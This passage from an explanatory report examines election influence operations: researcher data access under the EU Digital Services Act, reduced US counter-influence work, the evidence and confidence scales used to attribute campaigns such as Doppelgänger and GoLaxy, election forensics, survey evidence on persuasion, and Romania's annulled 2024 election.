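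The EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, requires large platforms to give vetted researchers access to data, and no US law does the same, according to The Regulatory Review. Under Article 40, researchers apply through a national regulator and must be studying risks to the EU. Since October 2025 they have been able to request data that isn't public. A platform can object that a request would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, and it might well object to a request for login records on those grounds.

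Even successful applications take time, so Article 40 is better suited to a careful study after an election than to a search in the last week before the vote. It is also less useful outside Europe, since a researcher who wants to study a campaign aimed only at Americans may struggle to show that it poses a risk to the EU.

In November 2025 X began showing the country or region where an account appears to be based, giving the public a rough version of a signal that only the platform had before. The label is useful when an account that claims to be in Texas is posting from another continent, but a proxy can produce a false location, and honest people travel or live abroad. The Iranian network of fake Americans that Meta described in its August report used only American and Canadian connections, so a location label might have made its accounts look more convincing.

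### Less help from the US government

Governments can also get evidence from intelligence agencies, which can spy on the operators. CNN (2026) reported that an FBI task force of about 30 people used to tell Facebook and Twitter what foreign spies were doing on their platforms. In the days before the 2024 election, the Foreign Malign Influence Center, part of the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, helped use intelligence to warn the public about Russian AI videos of supposed voter fraud.

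The Trump administration has since closed both. It also shut the State Department's centre for countering foreign propaganda, after Congress let its funding expire, and paused the election work of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). OPB's *Voting officials fear DHS may actually be a threat to elections* (2026) reports that in 2025 the administration also ended federal funding for a network that local election offices used to share information about threats.

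The government gave several reasons. Attorney General Pam Bondi said closing the FBI task force would free resources for "more pressing priorities" and reduce the risk of "weaponization". The intelligence office called its centre "redundant" and said other teams would take over its main functions. Trump and his advisers accuse CISA of censoring conservatives because, during his first term, it alerted platforms to posts with false information about voting.

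The censorship objection has more force when a government agency flags an American's post to a platform, because the platform may feel pressure to remove speech that is lawful even if it is false. Telling a platform that a foreign spy agency runs a particular account raises much less of a free speech problem, and that was the kind of information the FBI task force shared.

Critics argue that the cuts went too far. Just Security points out that the intelligence centre also explained how Iran was trying to undermine Trump, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the centre worked against him. Tim Haugh, who led the National Security Agency until Trump fired him, told CNN that the government now has fewer ways to expose or punish foreign operations. A former FBI official feared that if Russia interfered again, "we won't know it until after the fact".

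Some federal work continued in 2026. The Record's *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response to foreign election threats* reported that two intelligence officials would coordinate monitoring of election threats. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered military cyber and intelligence agencies to prioritise election defence, according to DiMolfetta's *Hegseth orders cyber, intelligence agencies to prioritize election defense* (2026). But Defense One (2026) noted that the annual US threat assessment omitted foreign threats to elections for the first time in nearly a decade.

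DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump admin's retreat from foreign-influence fight is weakening US defenses, sources say*, found that states and companies were reporting less federal help. CISA offered security assessments on a call with state officials 85 days before the election, but one source told PBS that states had already made plans to fill the gaps. The day before the vote, Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026) quoted a New York Times report that the agency would be "largely absent". In 2024, the agency had run a war room to exchange intelligence with the states.

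State officials' mistrust of the FBI made cooperation even harder. Lyngaas and Perez reported in *States’ mistrust of Trump’s fraud crusade could hinder fight against foreign influence* that these officials were becoming suspicious of even routine FBI contact because of the administration's pursuit of election fraud claims. A state official who finds a suspicious network may then hesitate to tell the FBI, which might be the only body able to connect the network to a foreign spy agency.

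Companies and private researchers still exposed several campaigns before the midterms, including the Russian one behind the Burke Institute and the Iranian one on Instagram. Nobody outside government can tell how many more the closed offices would have found. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, wants the government to resume alerting platforms to foreign campaigns and companies to publish regular reports on the scale of the campaigns they find.

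## How do investigators establish who was behind an operation?

Proving who ordered an influence operation usually requires payment records, internal documents or information from an insider. Investigators can often use posts and websites to show that two sets of accounts have the same operator, and sometimes to identify the country the operator works in, but this evidence rarely reveals the sponsor. AI has made attribution harder where investigators relied on style, such as foreign-sounding grammar. It has affected payment records and internal documents much less, because a sponsor still has to instruct and pay the people who do the work.

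### One operator, one country, one client

Suppose investigators in Port Ellery compare the sixty accounts that praise the harbour sale with twenty others that attack a local journalist. All eighty log in from the same three phones, so they probably have one operator. The phones connect from an office abroad, and the operator writes to a chatbot in that country's language, so the operator probably works there. This doesn't implicate that country's government, because the office could belong to a marketing firm that the shipping company hired. To name a client, investigators need evidence linking it to the operator, such as a contract, a payment or an order.

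Public statements often blur these claims. Smith, Pamment and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations*, distinguish four levels of precision:

- actors based in a country;
- people associated with an organisation, such as an army, which leaves open whether the army ordered the work;
- an organisation acting for a government;
- particular people working for that organisation on the government's behalf.

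"Kremlin-backed" could mean almost any level of government involvement. Pamment and Smith (2022) warn in *Attributing Information Influence Operations* that such undefined phrases confuse readers about a government's role.

Smith and colleagues also adapt a ten-step scale of state responsibility that Jason Healey designed for cyberattacks. Five of the steps show how the evidence has to change as the accusation gets more serious:

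| Level | What the state does | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| State-encouraged | Approves of the operation but doesn't control it | Officials repeat its claims |
| State-shaped | Gives some support, often informally | Correspondence, or shared board seats |
| State-coordinated | Coordinates outsiders and helps them | Contracts or technical assistance |
| State-ordered | Directs outsiders to act for it | Proof of command |
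| State-executed | Uses its own staff and resources | Proof that officials ran it |

Outsiders can usually see only the kind of evidence in the top row. A firm that repeats a government's slogans may have a contract with it, hope for one, or simply agree with it.

### Evidence from weakest to strongest

Language mistakes and working hours are weak evidence of who ran an operation. A SAUFEX training module for analysts lists bad grammar and benefit to a foreign country as reasons to investigate, not as proof of who was responsible. The PromptPasta accounts on X were active from roughly 8am to 8pm US Eastern time, which fits an American office, a scheduling program, or a contractor in Moscow working from 3pm to 3am.

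The language operators use is better evidence of who they are when they don't expect their audience to see it. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes the "water army" case, in which users asked in Simplified Chinese for risk assessments of protests, school bullying and petitioning. Such clues pointed to China, but not to a particular institution.

Shared infrastructure can be strong evidence or nearly worthless, depending on how many others use it. Smith and colleagues examined fondfbr.ru, the website of a Russian foundation set up by the late mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. The site shares a server address with about 1,700 others and renews a free security certificate roughly every 90 days. They accept that each feature can be innocent, but argue that the two together raise confidence in a link to an operation. This seems to overstate the evidence, because cheap hosting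 and free certificates tend to go together, and a small business's website could easily have both. Nearly all the evidence for a link comes from the foundation's public connection to Prigozhin.

The evidence was much better when the Institute for Strategic Dialogue looked for websites that helped the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik evade a 2022 EU ban. Its analysts linked a site to RT only if they found at least two technical matches. Some sites used RT's own name servers, the machines that direct visitors to a web address. Anyone can copy a logo or a snippet of tracking code, but using RT's name servers normally requires help from someone who runs them.

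Financial records often give the most direct link to whoever controls an operation. Smith and colleagues rate them as the strongest technical evidence and the hardest to get, since banks and payment companies usually release them only to law enforcement. The records still need interpreting, as with the invoices that led All Eyes on Wagner to a Politology coordinator. Those invoices showed who had subscribed to two chatbots, but not what the coordinator's superiors had asked for.

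Internal documents such as instructions, budgets and minutes of meetings can fill that gap. Investigators first have to establish that the documents are genuine, then decide which statements in them are true and which are boasts.

Court filings can combine all of these under oath, but their weight depends on the stage of the case. An indictment is only an accusation, and a US judge can approve a seizure if there is probable cause, a much lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a criminal conviction requires.

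Confessions can establish who ran an operation. In 2022 Pamment and Smith wrote only that Prigozhin "allegedly" owned the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg troll farm that targeted the 2016 US election. In February 2023 he announced that he had founded and run it. He had reasons to boast by then, and his statement didn't prove that the Kremlin had given him orders. Confessions can also be partial. IntelEye's co-founder admitted that the firm had given thousands of accounts to AI agents, but denied that this was an influence operation.

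### Frameworks for making the case

Pamment and Smith's framework sorts evidence into technical traces, behaviour and context, which includes a campaign's content, timing and likely beneficiaries. It adds a legal and ethical assessment, such as whether naming someone is proportionate. Each of these four categories can draw on open sources, a company's private data or classified intelligence, which gives a grid of 12 combinations. The grid is useful mainly for showing investigators where they lack evidence.

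They also reviewed 59 published reports. Nineteen made their own attribution, 26 cited somebody else's, ten added evidence to somebody else's, and four made none. Investigators can't always check the attributions they cite. Graphika, for example, couldn't independently verify one platform's finding that Russian military intelligence had run a network. Three reports that name the same sponsor may therefore all rely on one piece of evidence that none of their authors has seen.

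France treats analysing an operation and accusing a foreign government as separate steps. According to testimony at a hearing of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the French agency for detecting foreign digital interference, VIGINUM, looks for foreign involvement, misleading content and artificial amplification. It analyses how the operation works, and an accusation against a foreign power may follow. *Dénoncer publiquement la Russie* (Jalabert, Van Puyvelde and Maguire, 2025) says that France generally avoided making such accusations publicly for years, even when the evidence clearly pointed to Moscow, and changed course in May 2025.

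According to EU DisinfoLab (2026), VIGINUM developed the "Information Manipulation Set" to track operations without naming anybody, and agreed the concept with the EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS). A set contains the behaviours, tools and resources that analysts presume come from one actor, even if they don't know who that is. They can add new websites to it for years without identifying the sponsor. DFRLab's *Building a common operational picture of FIMI* (2026) presents these sets as a way to connect isolated incidents and raise standards of evidence. Sets also let platforms and web hosts act before anyone has proved who is responsible. But an early mistake can spread, because if an analyst adds an unrelated website to a set, its features become clues for finding others.

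Many incidents are never attributed. The EEAS (2026) recorded 540 incidents in 2025 and attributed 29% to Russia and 6% to China, leaving about 350 attributed to neither. It says both countries outsource work through covert networks, which makes attribution harder. These figures reflect what the EEAS monitors, so they don't measure each country's true share.

Whether to accuse a government is also a political decision. *Disinformation, Deterrence and the Politics of Attribution* (Hedling and Ördén, 2025) examines how liberal states use accusations to deter foreign operations. A government may instead stay silent to protect its sources or a trade relationship. The accusation itself can become politically disputed, as happened over Romania's annulled 2024 presidential vote.

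### What "high confidence" means

A confidence level is useful only if readers know which scale it comes from, because two organisations that both report "high confidence" may have quite different levels of doubt. Smith and colleagues compare several scales. An assessment that is 70% likely to be right is "medium" on STIX, a standard format for sharing threat data, but "high confidence" on the scale they give for Microsoft. On Smith and colleagues' own scale, "high" means at least 80%, which is "very high" on Microsoft's.

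US intelligence agencies use "likelihood" for how probable a conclusion is and "confidence" for how good the evidence behind it is. Someone who has tested a fair coin thousands of times can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. An analyst with one anonymous tip might think there is a 70% chance that a particular sponsor was responsible, but have low confidence because the next document could greatly change that estimate.

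Smith and colleagues' main worked example shows how hard it is to reason rigorously about attribution. It covers more than 130,000 messages about corruption in Ukraine from the second half of 2023, in which analysts had found 86 clusters they judged pro-Kremlin. The sources included 462 affiliated with Russia and 223 bots. From this and other evidence, Smith and colleagues concluded with high confidence that the campaign fell between state-shaped and state-coordinated. They listed the gaps in their case, including that they had no evidence of payments or contracts.

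The analysts selected the clusters partly because their claims matched Kremlin propaganda, so that match can't also count as evidence of Kremlin involvement. A group called the Digital Army of Russia told participants what to post, and those instructions are better evidence because they bear directly on who was organising the campaign. Without a contract or official correspondence, calling the campaign "state-shaped" seems easier to defend than calling it "state-coordinated".

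Palmertz, who helped update the 2022 framework, warns that confirmation bias may lead analysts who expect interference to find it in ambiguous data. He recommends combining several kinds of evidence, which helps only if they don't all depend on the same initial assumption.

### Doppelgänger and the Social Design Agency

Doppelgänger, the operation known for cloning news sites, is one of the few cases with public evidence of a common operator, its country and its client. On 4 September 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it was seizing 32 web domains, including an imitation of the *Washington Post*. In a sworn statement, an FBI agent attributed the campaign to three Russian organisations, including the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company. He alleged that Russia's Presidential Administration, and in particular its first deputy chief of staff, Sergei Kiriyenko, directed them.

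The domain records helped show that the sites belonged together. Internal documents attached to the statement supported the more serious accusation. They included plans for campaigns in several countries and notes that the agency's head, Ilya Gambashidze, took at meetings with government officials. A plan for the 2024 US election, the "Good Old USA Project", listed swing-state voters and video gamers among its target audiences.

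Later that month, a group of European news organisations, including *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and the Estonian outlet Delfi, reported on a large leak of the company's files. These files described the same kind of work as the earlier set, which makes it less likely that either set was forged. But both sets could have come from the same breach, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than if they had been obtained separately.

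The documents are much less reliable about results, since a government can direct and pay for an operation and still get misleading reports about it. The company counted nearly 34 million comments by its bots in the first four months of 2024, but it had a strong incentive to inflate that figure. The political scientist Thomas Rid, who examined the leak, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the company used Western reports about Doppelgänger to persuade its funders that the campaign was working.

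The 2024 evidence also doesn't by itself establish who runs Doppelgänger now. The look-alike domains that Alethea linked to it before the 2026 midterms resemble the earlier ones, but a contractor can lose staff, sell infrastructure or lose its client. Investigators need separate evidence linking each new part of the network to the old one, preferably evidence that is harder to copy than a cloned newspaper site.

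### What the GoLaxy papers prove

The papers from GoLaxy, the Beijing company whose files surfaced in 2025, are strong evidence of what the company wanted to do but much weaker evidence that it did it. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* reports that in April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a former government technologist at Vanderbilt University, a link to a collection of PDFs in Mandarin. Vanderbilt later published nearly 400 pages, so others could check the translations and the conclusions.

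An employee unhappy about pay and conditions appears to have leaked them, according to a New York Times report quoted by the AI Incident Database. That grievance is a believable motive for a real leak, but it could also have led the employee to leave things out.

GoLaxy's ties to the Chinese state are fairly well supported. A research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company in 2010, according to Defense One (2025), and the documents indicate that it worked with senior intelligence, party and military bodies. After the Times contacted GoLaxy, the company began removing references to its national security work for the government from its website. Still, Defense One found no public confirmation that the government directly controls the company, and evidence that GoLaxy worked for the government does not establish that the government ordered a particular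 campaign.

The evidence on what GoLaxy actually did is more disputed:

| Question | What the papers and related evidence support | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Did it plan AI-driven propaganda? | Yes, the papers describe systems for profiling people and spreading content | How much of this worked as described |
| Did it collect data on Americans? | A dossier covered 117 members of Congress | Whether anyone used it to send them propaganda |
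| Did it run campaigns? | Researchers say it targeted Hong Kong and Taiwan | Which accounts and posts it was responsible for |
| Did a government order them? | It had government and military clients | Who ordered any particular campaign |

GoLaxy denied building a bot network or doing any work related to elections or Hong Kong. It also denied specially collecting data on US officials. Its dossier on members of Congress makes that last denial hard to believe, although the company could have compiled the dossier entirely from public information.

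The researchers' wording has varied. In an essay reprinted by The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), they wrote that GoLaxy was "already undertaking such operations". In *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, Benson and Goldstein (2026) more cautiously describe it as a firm that "claims to have worked for" Chinese intelligence and the military. That caution makes sense because the documents come from a company with services to sell. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) describes GoLaxy as one of several for-profit firms that help the Communist Party influence opinion abroad, and such firms compete for contracts.

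Most of the papers are undated, and most of the dated ones come from 2020, 2022 and 2023. A campaign about Hong Kong in 2020 almost certainly didn't use anything like today's chatbots, so even solid proof of it wouldn't show that GoLaxy was running AI-driven operations at the time.

Proof of use would require matching a document to real-world activity. In one case, a hashtag connected a ChatGPT user's status report to real posts attacking Sanae Takaichi. For GoLaxy, the equivalent might be a dated list of account names, or a draft message that was later posted word for word.

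### When two operations share a picture

Operations often overlap, but an overlap may not show that the same people were behind them. One X account in the "Tech and Tariffs" network posted a cartoon containing an image of the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., apparently taking drugs. Accounts from "Nine-emdash Line", an earlier operation from China that OpenAI had exposed in October 2025, had shared the same imagery. OpenAI judged the overlap "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection", though it added to an impression that several Chinese efforts were amplifying one another on X.

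Bayes' rule shows why that was sensible. The odds that two operations have the same operator should change like this:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the overlap if they share an operator / chance of it if they don't)

Suppose an investigator initially puts the chance that one operator ran both networks at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The chance of finding a shared picture might be 60% if they had one operator and 20% if they didn't, since separate pro-China accounts often take material from the same places. Finding one then triples the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%, so a single operator is still less likely than not.

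Now suppose that both networks had used the same private recovery phone number, and that the chance of this was 60% if one operator ran both but only 0.2% if separate operators did. The odds that one operator ran both would rise to 75 to 1, a probability of nearly 99%. These numbers are invented, but private material really is stronger evidence than public material. Ten more shared pictures wouldn't each triple the odds, because both networks might have copied all ten from one Telegram channel.

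OpenAI was more confident in linking the tariff accounts to those that spread false stories about stolen ChatGPT data, because the two groups also interacted directly. For example, accounts spreading the stories reposted a message that a user in the tariff group had generated with ChatGPT.

OpenAI also considered motive. The false stories resembled earlier Chinese campaigns against Western rare-earth companies, and they came after a party meeting that had made AI a national priority. These facts help explain why somebody in China might attack OpenAI, but many people there had the same motive.

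### What AI changes

AI removes much of the accidental evidence of who wrote a text. An operator who once confused "the" and "a" can now produce fluent English, and a contractor in any country can produce the same polished comments. Two operations may sound alike only because they use the same model. Investigators who used to treat a shared style as evidence of a common source will need to ask how many unrelated users would get similar text from similar prompts.

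Where AI companies have logs, these partly make up for the loss, because operators still tend to write their prompts in their own language.

Payment trails and genuine internal documents matter as much as they did before AI, but AI makes documents easier to forge. The Russian operators in the Dark Clark case used ChatGPT to make fake leaks. An investigator who receives a large, convincing leak should therefore look for details a forger couldn't have known, such as an unpublished web address that turns out to exist, and for independent records of the same meetings or payments.

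Pamment and Smith warn that an operator can design a campaign to look like someone else's work, a tactic known as a false flag. During Alabama's 2017 Senate race, a small group of Democratic operatives tried to make it appear that Russian bots were supporting the Republican candidate, Roy Moore. The New York Times exposed the project the following year using an internal report. One participant described the work as a small experiment.

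A similar project would now be cheaper and more convincing, since an AI model could imitate the style of a known Russian network from a few hundred examples published in threat reports. Investigators can partly protect themselves by giving less weight to clues the audience was bound to notice, such as Russian names, and more to those the operator tried to hide. A skilled imitator might also plant a hidden clue, such as a foreign-language comment in a website's code, but faking a long payment history that matches a real company's accounts would be much harder.

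A campaign can also involve people who don't know whom they are working for, like the researchers hired by "Mia Clark", and people who join in because they agree with its message. In 2018 Facebook removed a group that a covert operator had created to promote a demonstration, after hundreds of real people had signed up. Investigators can correctly identify the organiser in such a case and still not know the loyalties of everyone who took part.

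Smith and colleagues recommend giving a range of confidence levels across a network instead of a single score. An official government account might get a high score and its anonymous supporters a low one. They also suggest that an analyst might withhold the name of a European who only repeats pro-Kremlin claims, but could justify publishing it if that person had direct links to a Russian company.

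## Can an election be checked for an influence operation after the vote?

Vote counts can't show whether an influence operation changed an election. Statistical tests of official results check for invented or altered numbers, but voters persuaded by an operation still cast genuine ballots. Surveys can measure persuasion more directly and can rule out large effects, but not the small ones that could decide a very close race. Investigators are better able to show that an operation took place. Romania annulled a presidential election in 2024 largely because of hidden online campaigning, but who was behind it is still disputed, and very little of the public evidence concerned AI.

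### Looking for invented numbers

Election forensics applies statistical tests to official vote counts to look for signs of manipulation. The simplest tests examine digits. Hicken and Mebane (2017) explain in *A Guide to Election Forensics* that numbers people have tampered with tend to have digit patterns that an honest count is unlikely to produce.

Many of these tests use Benford's law, which describes the digits in many large collections of real-world numbers. Under the law, the chance that a number begins with the digit *d* is log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), or about 30% for 1 and less than 5% for 9. The law works badly for the first digits of vote counts. If every polling station has about 1,000 voters and a candidate gets between 40% and 60% everywhere, nearly all of that candidate's totals will begin with 4 or 5 even without fraud. Researchers therefore often use the second digit, which should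 average 4.187 under Benford's law, slightly below the 4.5 expected if all ten digits were equally common.

The last digit of a candidate's vote total at each polling station should be close to random, so across 500 stations, about 100 totals should end in 0 or 5. A count of 140 would be very unlikely to occur by chance, and an investigator might suspect that officials had made up round numbers.

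A similar test has worked well in Russia. Johnson (2021), in *Constraining Localized Vote Tampering in the 2020 US Presidential Election*, describes research that found too many polling stations reporting turnout as a whole-number percentage, such as 80% instead of 80.7%. Officials most likely chose the percentage first and then worked out how many votes they needed.

Digit tests can also raise false alarms. Mebane himself has argued that ordinary politics, such as supporters of a small party voting tactically for a larger one, can change the second digits. People misapplied Benford's law to the 2020 US presidential election and circulated the results as evidence of fraud.

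### Turnout, vote share and eforensics

Other tests compare turnout with the winner's share of the vote. Stuffing a ballot box with votes for the winner raises both. On a chart of all polling stations, honest results should form one cluster, while heavy stuffing creates a second cluster where turnout and the winner's share are both close to 100%.

In 2012 Klimek and colleagues turned this idea into a simulation. Walter Mebane, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, developed it into a statistical model, now part of a software package called eforensics. The model assumes that each polling station had no fraud, "incremental fraud" that moved a moderate share of votes, or "extreme fraud" that moved nearly all of them. In simplified form, the leading candidate's recorded votes are:

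votes = *N* × [*t* × *v* + *m* × (1 − *t*) + *s* × *t* × (1 − *v*)]

*N* is the number of eligible voters, *t* is the true turnout and *v* is the candidate's true share of the vote. *m* is the share of non-voters for whom somebody manufactured a vote, and *s* is the share of opponents' votes that somebody stole. Both *m* and *s* are zero in an honest polling station. The software finds the mix of honest and fraudulent stations that best fits all the results, then estimates the probability of fraud at each one.

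Suppose a polling station in Port Ellery has 1,000 eligible voters. On the question of selling the harbour, 300 of them intend to vote yes, 300 intend to vote no and 400 plan to stay at home:

| What happens | Yes | No | Turnout | Yes share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 300 | 300 | 60% | 50% |
| Officials turn 25% of non-voters and no votes into yes votes | 475 | 225 | 70% | 68% |
| Officials turn 95% of both into yes votes | 965 | 15 | 98% | 98% |
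| Officials change 60 no votes to yes | 360 | 240 | 60% | 60% |
| Online posts persuade 60 no voters | 360 | 240 | 60% | 60% |

The last two rows have identical totals, so no test of the totals alone can tell them apart. If the posts persuaded people equally across the town, every polling station would shift by about the same amount and none would stand out. If the posts worked only in a few neighbourhoods, those might stand out, but the model could then label genuine votes as fraud.

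The same problem applies to turnout. An operation that persuades 40 people to vote yes instead of staying home produces the same totals as an official who invents 40 yes votes.

Even tests that use information about voters can miss small shifts. Johnson predicted each US county's 2020 result from 672 demographic measures and its results in the two previous presidential elections. The typical error was 1.5 percentage points. He suggests some of this error may come from local influences missing from his data, such as a newspaper endorsement that shifts a county by a few points. An influence operation that moved a county by one point would be hidden within this error. One that moved every county by a point would be even harder to detect, because the model is fitted to the same election's results and its predictions would include the shift.

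AI makes no difference to any of this, because election forensics never examines the posts.

### South Korea's false alarm

Shortly after South Korea's April 2020 parliamentary election, Mebane published a working paper estimating that a significant share of the winning party's votes might be "fraudulent". According to Votebeat's *A warning from Korea*, local politicians and online commentators used the paper to argue that the election had been stolen. The country's Supreme Court investigated and found no evidence of misconduct.

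Mebane's analysis had serious weaknesses. He got the data from an anonymous person with a Proton Mail address, and noted at the time that the data seemed to be missing about 100,000 votes and an entire constituency. He doesn't speak Korean and didn't ask local election officials whether he had understood their system. Korean politicians and academics said he had misunderstood how the country reports its results.

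Mebane warned in the paper that "frauds" in his model "may or may not be results of malfeasance and bad actions". That warning had little effect on how people used his findings. Inbok Rhee, a political scientist at Yonsei University, told Votebeat that the Korean words people used for "fraud" strongly imply deliberate wrongdoing. More than 30,000 people signed a petition for a full recount, and election authorities counted ballots by hand in 2024 partly to address such doubts. Mebane has since taken the paper down because it contained errors.

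Rhee and his colleagues later tested how such claims affect voters. They presented South Koreans with a hypothetical claim by a prominent foreign academic that fraud was substantially likely. The claim made participants more likely to believe that fraud had occurred and less confident in the election.

A mistaken forensic finding could help an influence operation meant to undermine trust in voting, because a professor's statistics would make its message much more convincing than an anonymous post would. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said Russia was trying to undermine that trust before the 2026 US midterms with messages telling Americans not to trust institutions or voting machines (Matishak, 2026, *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*).

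### What surveys can measure

Researchers can look for persuasion more directly by asking voters what they think and checking what they saw. In the best-known study of this kind, published in *Nature Communications* in 2023, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 American Twitter users in April and October 2016. They also collected posts from the accounts these users followed, to work out how often posts from Russia's Internet Research Agency could have appeared in each user's feed.

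One percent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to posts from the Russian accounts, and strong Republicans could have seen about nine times as many of these posts as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average user had about four posts a day from these accounts in their feed, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's political views, polarisation or voting. One reason may be that the most exposed people mostly supported Donald Trump already, so there were few votes left to win.

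The study covered only Twitter, and only accounts Twitter had identified. It couldn't measure whether people read the posts. It also didn't cover Russia's campaigns on Facebook and Instagram or the effect of the Democratic emails that Russian hackers stole and leaked.

Sample size is another limit. Johnson notes that about 80,000 votes across three states decided the 2016 election. That's roughly 0.6% of the votes cast in those states, so the result could have changed if about 0.3% of voters had switched sides. A simple comparison between two halves of a 1,500-person survey has a margin of error of about five percentage points. Interviewing the same people twice, as this study did, reduces that margin, but not to a fraction of a point. The findings are good evidence against a large effect from these accounts, but they can't rule out one big enough to change the result of an extremely close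 election.

Experiments can measure smaller effects because researchers decide who sees what. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues tested articles on 8,221 Americans. About 24% of those who read no article agreed with the propaganda's main claims, compared with 47% of those who read the original foreign propaganda and 44% of those who read versions by GPT-3, a model that is now badly outdated.

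Those are big effects, but the researchers gave people the articles and asked for their opinions straight afterwards. Suppose an article raises agreement by 20 percentage points, but only 2% of Port Ellery's voters read it and only a tenth of the effect lasts until the vote. Overall agreement would then rise by 0.04 points, or four voters in 10,000. An estimate like this depends at least as much on how many people read the article and how long its effect lasts as on how well AI writes.

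### Why reach is not effect

Investigators usually have much better data on how far a post spread than on whether it persuaded anyone. Ben Nimmo, an investigator who later joined OpenAI, introduced the Breakout Scale in 2020. Its six categories are:

| Category | How far the material spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or one community on each of several platforms |
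| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media coverage |
| 5 | Amplification by celebrities or other prominent people |
| 6 | A policy response, or a call for violence |

The scale helps investigators decide which operations need attention first and discourages them from overreacting to every fake account. But an operation can reach a high category without changing anyone's mind, because a politician who angrily condemns a story can spread it as effectively as one who believes it.

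OpenAI put Dark Clark, the Russian operation behind the hoax about Peruvian schools, in Category 5. It had never rated an operation that highly before. The rating doesn't show whether people who read about the hoax changed their views.

### Romania's annulled election

On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a little-known candidate, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with almost 23% of the vote. Polls had put him below 1% four weeks earlier and at only 10.6% in the last few days before the vote. He declared no campaign spending and campaigned almost entirely online, mainly on TikTok, which had nearly 9 million users in Romania, a country of 19 million people. On 6 December the Constitutional Court annulled the entire election.

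Two days before the ruling, the Romanian president's office published declassified intelligence files. According to the files, almost 25,000 pro-Georgescu TikTok accounts had become very active in the two weeks before the vote. Of these, 797 had existed since 2016 but had done very little until 11 November. The intelligence service said each account used a different IP address, which made it impossible to link them by address. A sudden burst of activity is suspicious, especially from old, quiet accounts, but real supporters also become more active just before an election.

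A French review of the case, VIGINUM's *Manipularea algoritmilor și instrumentalizarea influencerilor* (2025), relied mostly on the Romanian files, TikTok's statements and work by journalists and researchers, so it doesn't independently confirm the 25,000 figure. It describes Telegram and Discord channels, some dating from 2022, that supplied ready-made videos and instructions for editing them so that TikTok would treat them as original. The channels also carried instructions to praise Georgescu in comments under popular posts, including his rivals' posts. If enough accounts did this, TikTok's recommendation system would show him to more people.

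TikTok told the Romanian authorities that this was the work of "coordinated volunteers". If so, many of the accounts were coordinated but not inauthentic.

Between December 2024 and January 2025, after the first round, TikTok also removed a network of 27,217 fake accounts (VIGINUM gives 27,199). Unlike the 25,000 accounts in the intelligence files, these mainly promoted the nationalist party AUR, and Georgescu only "to a lesser extent". They posted more comments than videos.

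### Who paid in Romania?

More than 100 influencers, with over 8 million active followers in total, posted videos encouraging people to vote and describing an ideal candidate without naming one. Coordinated accounts then filled the comments with Georgescu's name. The influencers received roughly €78 per 20,000 followers through FameUp, a Romanian marketing platform, and most didn't disclose that the posts were paid. VIGINUM believes the influencers didn't realise they were helping Georgescu.

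In December 2024 the Romanian news site Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced the payments for this campaign to the National Liberal Party, which was part of the government and had its own candidate. The party acknowledged paying for a campaign to encourage voting but suggested that somebody had diverted it to help Georgescu. That is plausible, since anyone can comment on somebody else's video. Payment records are normally some of the best evidence for attribution, but here they led to a party with no obvious reason to help him.

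Bogdan Peșchir, a Romanian citizen, gave at least $381,000 through TikTok's gift feature to influencers who supported Georgescu. VIGINUM says these gifts could amount to undeclared campaign funding.

A third line of investigation began with emails offering influencers €1,000 to share a video. The sender, FA Agency, claimed to be South African. *Le Monde* found that it was a front for the Polish branch of a company that markets online casinos. VIGINUM found technical links between FA Agency, the casino marketer and a Ukrainian advertising firm whose head had publicly supported Ukraine against Russia, but VIGINUM could not identify the client.

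The intelligence files suggested that a foreign state was involved, and Romanian officials pointed to Russia, but in February 2025 VIGINUM still described the sponsor as unknown. The evidence showed organised and partly hidden promotion but didn't establish that Russia had directed it.

The court cited other grounds for its decision, namely breaches of electoral law that it said had distorted the vote, particularly the lack of transparency about campaign funding. A candidate who declares no spending while other people secretly pay for his promotion may have broken the law even if no foreign state is involved. Whether that justified cancelling the election is harder to judge, because nobody had shown how many votes the promotion won. VIGINUM says that a candidate's prominence online isn't enough to explain why people voted for him. If the campaign counts as one influence operation, the annulment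 would put it in Category 6 of the Breakout Scale, even though its effect on voters is unknown.

The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, published a report in January 2025 on when courts may annul elections, without judging the Romanian decision itself. It said that courts should annul elections only in exceptional circumstances, should explain which violations they found and why these could have affected the result, and should not rely solely on classified intelligence. It recognised that violations involving online campaigns are particularly hard to prove. Its standards seem like a sensible minimum, because voters whose election is annulled need to be able to examine the reasons.

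Later findings haven't settled the dispute. In September 2025 Romania's prosecutor general charged Georgescu over an alleged plot against the constitutional order and accused Russia of running a broader online campaign. Georgescu denies wrongdoing, and the charges still have to be tested in court. In February 2026 Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee published documents in which TikTok told the European Commission that it had found no evidence of a coordinated network of 25,000 accounts tied to Georgescu's campaign. TikTok had a reason to play down activity on its platform, and the committee was trying to show that European regulators were censoring speech, but TikTok was directly disputing the most widely quoted number in the case.

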